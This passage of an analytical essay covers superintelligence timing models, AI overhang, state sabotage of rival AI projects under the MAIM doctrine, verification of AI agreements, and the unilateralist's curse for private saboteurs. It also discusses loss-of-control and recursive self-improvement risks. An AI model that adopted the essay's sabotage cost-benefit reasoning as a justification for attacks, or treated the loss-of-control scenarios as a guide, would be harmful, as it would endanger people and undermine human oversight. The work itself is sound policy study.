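| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

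A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and progress on safety is moderate. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the safety work is finished before a long delay is needed if progress is very fast.

Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls each year by 1 per cent of its current level, the basic model implies that people should launch at once. If they value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once. If they also value additional years less the more they already have, they should wait about four years. Each of these assumptions is reasonable, and nobody could confidently choose among them.

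The death rate is a more serious problem. Bostrom models 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people with decades left will die towards the end of them, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.8 per cent into his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to nearly eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, though still years, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

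People also have conflicting interests in the timing, which the average doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch that a dying 80-year-old would not live to see. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a policy which gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster. They might still prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks people's concern for their elderly parents roughly offsets this.

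### Counting future people too

For someone who gives future generations equal weight, a few years' delay takes almost nothing from a future that might last for millions of years. The main risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, ruins that future first. Suppose that k is now the yearly chance of such a disaster and equals 0.1 per cent, which is again only an assumption. With a 20 per cent AI risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait becomes 29 years, by which time the risk is below 1 per cent. Under Bostrom's assumptions about living people, the best wait was eight months for the same risk and rate of progress.

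Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this wider point of view if they lowered the risk of extinction. He set the wider view aside in 2026 and says he may never get round to analysing it. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter defending the paper describes concern for living people as one part of a more plausible ethical view. This is reasonable, but a reader who takes the short waits as advice is relying on that part alone. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

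Even on the wider view, some risk can be worth taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the one-off risk of launching advanced AI against the accumulating risk from everything else, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster economic growth could improve the odds of long-term survival. He thought humanity might be in a period when it can build doomsday weapons but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use, and that growth would shorten this period. Both arguments depend on the other dangers being large compared with the danger from AI.

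Binder also warns that a new safety technique could leave humanity facing more risk than before, even though it makes the system safer. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should, so the technique might lead them to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

### What lowers the risk

In each of these models, a delay reduces the risk only if people use it to do something they would otherwise have done too late or not at all.

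A delay is most obviously useful for safety research, but how useful depends on when it comes. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and before they put it into wide use. Researchers can then study the actual system and use its abilities in their own work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

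Those lengths are exactly the points at which Bostrom assumed progress would slow down, so the calculation adds little to the assumption. It does support his general rule, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before using it widely. In several of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI years sooner than it would arrive by default, so his model can be used to argue for speeding up today.

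Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, takes nearly the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The project doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligence safe, even if AI models do much of the research. It wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Bostrom's plan requires someone to stop when AGI is within reach, its value is greatest and rivals are close behind. He says the leading developer is only a small number of months ahead. That lead might be long enough for his shortest pause, but a 1.3-year pause would require rivals to stop too.

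Evidence can make a delay more useful even if the system doesn't improve. Bostrom models a series of tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, but people are better off overall because they don't wait needlessly for systems that keep passing. A fixed delay can't adjust to test results in this way, but the tests don't help if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results.

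A delay can also give governments time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that the supply chain for advanced chips gives governments considerable leverage. Institutions may matter more than research in the short run, because a known safety method lowers the risk only if developers have to use it. But their effect is hard to include in p(D), because a treaty might do nothing for three years while diplomats negotiate and then lower the risk sharply when it takes effect.

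The risk can also rise during a delay if only the careful developers wait, as Alexander feared. A company that waits a year might cut the risk from its own model from 20 to 17 per cent and still increase the overall risk, because less careful developers kept working.

### The overhang objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to Grace's essay, arguing that slowing AI could create an overhang. Chips would keep improving, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more from each chip. When the limits ended, developers could combine several years of these advances in a single jump. Society would have less experience with moderately capable AI, and a dangerous system would have more computing power. Bostrom adds that a pause could last until dangerous models ran on consumer hardware, which no government could control.

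Even a modest overhang can matter. In the example at the start of this section, with k at 1 per cent, a year's delay is no longer worthwhile if the later jump adds about 2.2 percentage points to the risk.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on computing power leads to rapid progress later only under two conditions. The limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been without the limit. Governments can influence the first condition by raising a cap gradually instead of removing it all at once, but they wouldn't have that chance if a treaty collapsed.

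The second condition depends partly on where better algorithms come from. If researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, limiting it slows algorithmic progress too, and less unused knowledge builds up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this assumption in its model of how the length of tasks AI can complete will grow. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. The paper calls the assumption contestable and notes that it rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI improves itself rapidly without more hardware. Scarce computing power might also push researchers to look harder for efficient methods, which would make the overhang worse.

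The value of a delay also depends on the kind of limit. A ban on large training runs lets companies keep buying chips to use when the ban ends. The proposal to make inference-only chips would stop them from stockpiling hardware that could train new models, though factories would presumably go back to making training chips when the pause ended. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise over time, at a rate that governments can change as they learn more. It argues that a complete pause that comes too early can leave no more time at the critical stage than there would have been anyway. The essay proposes capping the total computing power used for AI research, taxing use below the cap at rising rates, and limiting individual training runs as a backstop.

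Given these replies, the overhang objection bears more on how to slow development than on whether to slow it. It is strongest against a short, complete pause that has a fixed end date and does not limit chip production, and weak against a gradual slowdown that also covers research.

Overhang is one of fourteen ways Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Others include secret projects, military control of AI, a temporary ban that becomes permanent, and radicalised campaigners who turn to violence. Several of the fourteen involve failing to achieve a real pause, so they count against a badly designed attempt more than against delay itself. A permanent ban, however, could result from a pause that worked. Bostrom would consider that a disaster because everyone alive would die without ever getting the benefits.

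### How much time real measures would buy

How long a measure lasts can be very different from how long it delays AI development. The AI Futures Project estimated the delay from three measures under discussion in late 2026, using its own model of how AI speeds up AI research.

A company might postpone a pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks while continuing its other research, as Anthropic did. The project's median estimate is that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Presumably the delay is so short because staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models in the meantime.

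A 14-day waiting period would apply again with every new model. If developers kept to it throughout the acceleration of AI research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay grows because each improved model starts contributing to the next one later.

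These figures are medians from wide ranges, and the project stresses that they are highly uncertain. The 60-to-90-day estimate assumes that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model, which the project considers generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies might avoid some of the delay by making many small improvements. The estimates also come from a model in which AI greatly accelerates AI research. If that acceleration were weak, keeping new models out of research would delay progress less.

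With a starting risk of 20 per cent and k at 1 per cent, the break-even formula favours a two-month delay if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.13 percentage points. If the risk fell steadily by three points a year, two months would lower it by half a point, well above that threshold. The delay might lower the risk further, because Amodei's rule wouldn't stop a company from using its new model for safety research. Such a delay would resemble the late pause that Bostrom favours, repeated with each new model.

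The AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting period but thinks it far too short. It wants a slowdown of many years, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project would have the United States use an early pause to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, and look for ways to slow China down.

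## When states consider sabotage

A government that cannot persuade a rival to slow down may consider damaging the rival's AI project instead. The best-known explanation of why a state would take such a risk comes from the study of war and predates modern AI.

### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, given how wasteful war is. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on roughly that outcome at the start and avoid the losses of fighting. One reason they may fail to agree is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

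Suppose a declining state and a rising one are dividing 100 units, of which 10 arrive this year and 90 in later years. Each would lose 10 units by going to war. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10, or 60 units, to it and 20 to its rival. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 65 and 35. By next year, however, the declining state's chance of winning will have dropped to 20 per cent, and fighting for the remaining 90 units will be worth only 0.2 × 90 − 10, or 8 units. The rising state can promise to keep to the split, but next year it could offer as little as 8 units without provoking a war. Even if the declining state receives all 10 of this year's units, it can expect only 18 in total. It therefore attacks, although neither side has misjudged the other.

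Advanced AI might shift power much faster than ordinary economic growth does. Foreign governments might most fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling," in which the United States uses an AI-based advantage to threaten their countries' survival. A government that expected this might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

### When sabotage looks worthwhile

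A simple condition captures most of the reasoning. Sabotage tempts a state when

q × r × L > E

Here q is the chance that the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, r is the chance that sabotage prevents this, L is the loss if the rival gains that advantage, and E is the expected loss from retaliation.

In an example with invented figures, war with the rival and domination by the rival each count as a loss of 100. If q is 20 per cent and r is 50 per cent, the left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10. Sabotage is then tempting if its chance of starting a war is below 10 per cent. The table shows how this limit changes with the estimates.

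| Estimate | q | r | L | Sabotage tempts if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 50% | 100 | 10% |
| Rival is unlikely to gain the advantage | 5% | 50% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Sabotage is unlikely to work | 20% | 10% | 100 | 2% |
| Domination is half as bad as war | 20% | 50% | 50 | 5% |
| All three of these at once | 5% | 10% | 50 | 0.25% |
| Rival is close and sabotage is reliable | 50% | 80% | 100 | 40% |

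Because the terms multiply, moderate disagreements about each one become a huge disagreement about their product. The last two rows differ by a factor of 160, and nobody has data that would rule out either of them, so two advisers could look at the same intelligence and in good faith recommend opposite actions.

The easiest term to misread is r, the chance that sabotage changes who wins. This can be far lower than the chance that the operation succeeds. Setting a rival back by three months could erase a three-month lead but would achieve almost nothing against a two-year lead.

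Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Suppose q is equally likely to be zero or 40 per cent, and E is 8. Acting now yields 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 − 8, or 2 units on average. If better intelligence would soon reveal the true figure, the state could wait and act only in the bad case, where it would gain 12. That case has a 50 per cent chance, so waiting is worth 6. But if the rival used the delay to protect its project and r fell to 25 per cent, waiting would be worth only 1, and the state would do better to act at once. A government that expects sabotage to become less effective can therefore have reason to act before it knows whether there is a threat.

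In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon himself doubts that AI would give any country such a large advantage over a nuclear power. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or intercept every one it launched. Either would require thousands of steps to go right without a realistic rehearsal, and the enemy could add decoys or find other ways to deliver its bombs. North Korea is tiny and poor compared with its adversaries, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that an AI-driven economic boom wouldn't let anyone conquer China or the United States either.

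If he is right, q is small and the case for sabotage between those two countries mostly disappears. But leaders will act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, writing in the same collection, thinks that beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the technology's actual progress. He also thinks that China's leaders might not want to attack. They might let American companies make the advances first, obtain the results through espionage and try to put them to better use.

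### How MAIM would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the temptation to sabotage could promote stability. They think the great powers can already disrupt one another's AI projects and would do so before accepting a rival's dominance. If every government understands this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

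MAIM aims to deter bids for dominance, not AI development in general. Countries would go on using AI in their economies and armed forces. The clearest sign of such a bid is fully automated recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". Other states have reason to fear both its success, which might give the developer overwhelming power, and its failure, which might produce a system that nobody controls.

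Those states must then be able to tell such a project from an ordinary data centre that serves customers. At first they would rely on spying. Later, the threat of sabotage might persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would make mistakes less likely.

Finally, the rival has to believe the threat. Governments would announce an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses ranging from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres or wider hostilities. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their projects so well that sabotage became impossible, which means each country would leave some of its most valuable property open to attack.

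MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because a state acts before its rival's project is finished, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which answers the main critics of the original proposal, compares acting early in this way to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### The critics and the replies

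In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that nobody knows where the red line is. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis agrees in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives his own view rather than the institute's. He thinks a line at fully automated research comes dangerously late. An earlier line based on research ability alone is also hard to draw, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably gets better at AI research too, and even its developers can't predict by how much.

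Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge number of AIs designing the next generation without human help is a clear enough line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Governments could start with a vague warning and clarify it through regular talks.

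The point about vagueness is fair, but a blackout across half a country is an easier case than AI because it is obvious and everyone knows that causing one is hostile. Automating a little more research each month is legal and profitable, and the company doing it may not know when it has crossed the line.

A second difficulty is seeing what the rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, describes this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to spot. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread across many laboratories. A spy who learns how close a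 rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so monitoring is hard to distinguish from theft.

Arnold worries that a government might miss a real bid for dominance, or might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for a harmless cloud-computing service. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 5 in 100 suspicious projects are real bids, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They would raise about 14 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be false, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

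Inspections would help, but Abecassis considers the argument for them circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a red line, yet it needs the inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but a doctrine of acting on suspicion makes a mistaken suspicion more dangerous unless the inspections come first.

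The third objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that, under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took this risk seriously might prefer to risk American dominance instead. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned in a March 2025 RAND commentary that states might also attack too early because they had misjudged a rival's progress. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

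Hendrycks and Khoja think that sabotaging the AI projects of a country that seeks total dominance is self-defence rather than aggression, because that country has already threatened everyone else. They expect norms to change as governments realise what superintelligence could do. They also argue that escalating in small steps gives a rival the chance to back down, and that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it had no milder way to interfere.

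Both papers cite the American nuclear threat, but it seems to support the critics' case more. If the threat really has deterred cyberattacks on American infrastructure, it should also deter a damaging attack on American AI projects. Mueller observes that an untraceable operation would be harder to deter. Governments will probably find minor sabotage easy and attractive but hesitate to do anything severe enough to stop a determined rival.

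The last major objection is that sabotage would delay a project without preventing its success. Abecassis argues that developers could recover lost work and replace damaged equipment. In the war games he knows of, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, and both continued at a slower pace. He says the sample is limited, but he has yet to see an exercise in which even unrestricted attacks stopped AI development. Threatening to attack targets unrelated to AI might deter more effectively but would make escalation far more likely.

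Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. If sabotage works half the time, a country that keeps going still has an even chance of success, but it has none if it stops.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone completely. Even a state that refuses to give up would have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The threat could also steer that state towards less dangerous research. MAIM only has to work for some years, until governments can set up something more stable.

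A stronger reply to the RAND commentary would have been that stopping is considerably more attractive if both countries do it, because each gives up its own chance of dominance but no longer has to fear the other's. That reply works only if each can see that the other has stopped, so it turns MAIM into a form of arms control. Abecassis similarly recommends drawing the red lines earlier, around the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, where other states can see a violation and have time to respond. Some benefits of advanced AI would be lost or delayed as a result.

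### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have sabotaged and bombed nuclear programmes since the Second World War, so there is some evidence about r and E. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled a dataset of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either when the two countries had already fought each other, when their foreign policies diverged widely, and when the country developing the technology was highly autocratic.

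Some of these conditions apply to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and have very different political systems and interests. But many of the attacks came during wars already under way, such as the Second World War and the Iran–Iraq War, when the attacker had less to fear from retaliation. The main targets, Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, also had no nuclear weapons. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Both countries have lived with the result ever since, which is a reason to question a leader's claim that a rival's success would be intolerable.

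The most disputed case is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Defenders of the strike say that the reactor could have given Saddam Hussein plutonium for a bomb, and that he still had no bomb ten years later. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that French technicians and international inspectors would have noticed any misuse. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret programme. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, claimed that the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. His reliability has been questioned, but historians generally accept that the programme expanded greatly. It ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

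Nobody can say with confidence how much time the Osirak attack gained, because that depends on what Iraq would otherwise have done. It may have closed one route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor was a clearer success, because Syria did not retaliate and never rebuilt the reactor.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Abecassis estimates that it damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Some American officials estimated that Stuxnet and related efforts had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium continued to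 grow. But the worm doesn't seem to have provoked anything close to a war, so it is better evidence that states can carry out covert sabotage without starting a war than that such sabotage works.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Early American estimates of how long this would delay Iran's nuclear program also varied, from a few months to about two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which left other governments less able to see what it was doing.

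Judging by this record, an attack can delay a program by a few months to many years, and the target may respond by hiding its work and trying harder. Some features of AI would shorten the delay. Knowledge is easier to copy than enriched uranium, and a large industry already makes the equipment for commercial reasons. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply of the best chips is fragile enough for powerful states to interrupt it for months or years. A few months might also matter more in AI than they did in Iraq or Iran. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay to American work could erase the lead. China could then move ahead, and the United States would have the same reasons for sabotage that China had before.

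### A verified agreement instead

Iran's programme also allows a rare comparison between sabotage and an agreement. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up almost all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. This limited its capacity far more than Stuxnet had, without damaging anything. But the deal depended on continued support from the governments involved. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

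The condition for sabotage compares it only with doing nothing. When an agreement is possible, a government should also compare sabotage with the agreement. If q is 20 per cent, r is 50 per cent, L is 100 and E is 8, sabotage yields a net gain of 2. An agreement with a 40 per cent chance of preventing the rival's dominance would be worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 100, or 8, before its costs. If the state's own restraint cost it 3, the agreement would yield 5. In this example the agreement is the better choice even though it is less reliable, because it is much less likely to start a war.

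Sabotage and an agreement to slow AI development both depend on detecting a rival's work. A state planning sabotage has to find a project that the rival is trying to hide, and can't ask questions without revealing its interest. Inspectors under an agreement start from a list of declared sites and can ask for an explanation when something looks wrong. If they raise a false alarm, it leads to an argument and perhaps another visit. An agreement may still require stronger proof in practice, because a legislature may refuse to give up a national advantage unless it is nearly certain that the other side has done the same.

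AI is unusually difficult to inspect. During the Cold War, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that inspectors can't similarly tell how a model will behave from its code and its weights (the numbers set during training). Large training runs are easier to detect because they need big data centres and a lot of electricity. An agreement would therefore do better to limit computing power than to define forbidden behaviour.

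*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on ways to prove what a data centre has been doing without revealing its secrets. In November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it required about 72 times as much computing power as running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Inspectors might limit the extra computing by checking only a small sample of replies. The bigger limitation is that FlashProve covers the use of a finished model, while a treaty on dangerous development would mostly need to check training and research.

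Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready for a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, thinks that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. If he is right, governments could verify a very strict agreement now, but it would be extremely expensive. A milder agreement that let companies keep selling AI services would need technology that doesn't fully exist, which is a problem for anyone who wants to begin with a modest slowdown.

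The inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday described to Nautilus might avoid this problem. Inspectors would have less need to monitor what each data centre was doing, but they would still have to watch the factories and account for older chips.

"Plan A", a proposed deal between the United States and China, relies more on supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and companies that train models would publish basic information about their work. Eventually, either government could halt the chips in the data centres at any time. Each would then have the power MAIM is meant to provide, but could use it without damaging anything and switch the chips back on after a mistake. A new danger is that a government might use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

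Technology can't settle how much doubt a government should tolerate. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests. AI negotiations could end similarly, because each additional check may expose commercial or military secrets. The article suggests a more modest bargain in which each side declares its largest training runs and accepts monitoring of them but can still carry them out. This would reduce the danger of surprise but wouldn't directly slow anyone down.

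Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a route to an agreement, because wary rivals won't accept limits that nobody can enforce. A treaty does need some way to deal with cheating, but preparing to sabotage a rival also makes inspections harder to negotiate. A country that expects an attack has good reason not to tell its rival where its most important data centres are and what they do.

Developing better verification makes sense under either approach. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up this work, even though they aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They argue that without preparation, a government that later wants an agreement may have no way to verify compliance.

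### How to make preventive war less likely

Mueller groups the ways a country can avert an attack into three, each of which changes a different part of the condition for sabotage. The country can protect its projects, which lowers r; threaten retaliation, which raises E; or reassure its rival, which lowers q or L.

Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. It also takes time to build, and a rival may decide to attack before it is finished. Retaliation is a credible response to a missile strike but a poor one to covert damage that nobody can confidently trace. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would combine protection and the threat of retaliation with secrecy about its progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation.

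Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. This is the commitment problem, and they think AI makes it worse in two ways. The United States might behave well today because other countries can still punish it, so its current behavior is weak evidence of how it would act once they couldn't. Its intentions might also change, because new leaders took office or because gaining so much power changed the current leaders.

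An ordinary public promise is therefore weak evidence of peaceful intent, since an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it later. Promises usually gain credibility because breaking them harms whoever made them. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and a country that had been overpowered could do little to punish anyone.

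Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it. These address the commitment problem more directly, but some of the most effective ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Full reassurance is probably out of reach if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Real governments are much less certain, so they are easier to reassure. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would use such an advantage to trample it, and counts being trampled as a loss of 100. L is then 60. With q at 20 per cent and r at 50 per cent, the left side of the condition is 6, so sabotage is tempting if E is 5. If American restraint lowered the rival's estimate to 40 per cent, the left side would fall to 4, and sabotage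 would no longer be tempting even though the rival remained suspicious.

Some Americans may see this as a concession to an enemy. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would benefit too, because a war with a major power would be terrible even if the United States won. They note that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even when that made it less able to win a nuclear war. Government restraint might not be enough, however, if private companies own the most powerful models. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work on the board game Go as an extension of American state power, so Beijing may not care much whether a model belongs to a company or the government.

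Specialists disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find good reasons to doubt that one will happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed country over something that looks as harmless as training a model.

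War between the United States and China is still possible. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might take that risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. Secret cyberattacks could leave both sides thinking they would win, because neither would know how badly its own systems had been compromised. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

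Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence is an unreliable protection against war. Rendall and his co-authors note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may be less likely to start a preventive war but may also underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. If a dramatic advance changed these leaders' minds, they could become frightened before they had agreed on any way to inspect or reassure one another.

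The three risks in the paper's title are that a rival wins the race, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of AI altogether. Racing faster might reduce the leading country's risk of losing, but it increases the risks of war and loss of control. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to prioritize safety, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose.

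A slowdown can reassure a rival in a way that a promise of good behaviour can't, because it lowers the chance that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage. The rival then has less need to guess how that country would use one. A slowdown also gives both sides more time to investigate an alarm before they respond. But a country that slows down can speed up again, and unless others can check its work, they may suspect it of continuing the fastest part in secret.

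## When individuals or small groups consider sabotage

A private person who believes that AI will soon kill everyone may reason much as a frightened government does, weighing what sabotage might prevent against what it might provoke. But governments have at least some claim to act for their citizens, and they have intelligence agencies, lawyers and allies who may tell them that they have misread the evidence. An individual has no mandate and usually knows little more than what is in the news.

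A government can also negotiate. MAIM's threat of sabotage is useful only because the state making it can promise to hold back if its rival does. Nobody can make that deal with a lone saboteur, who can't verify that a company has stopped or promise that others with the same fears will hold back.

Most of the harm also falls on other people. Someone who attacks a company risks prison, but a night guard may get hurt, and lawful campaigners may lose public trust because of an act they never agreed to. A private person applying the condition for state sabotage, q × r × L > E, is likely to overestimate r, the chance that the act changes the outcome, and to leave out most of E.

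### The unilateralist's curse

Sabotage would happen too often even if everyone who considered it were careful and unselfish. This is because when many people can each take a step alone, the person who thinks best of it decides for everyone, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose an act would do more harm than good, 20 people could carry it out, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them acts. With 100 people, the chance is over 99 per cent. A large movement can have the same problem even if its members are very sensible. If 10,000 people each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of making this mistake, there would be a 63 per cent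 chance that at least one of them made it.

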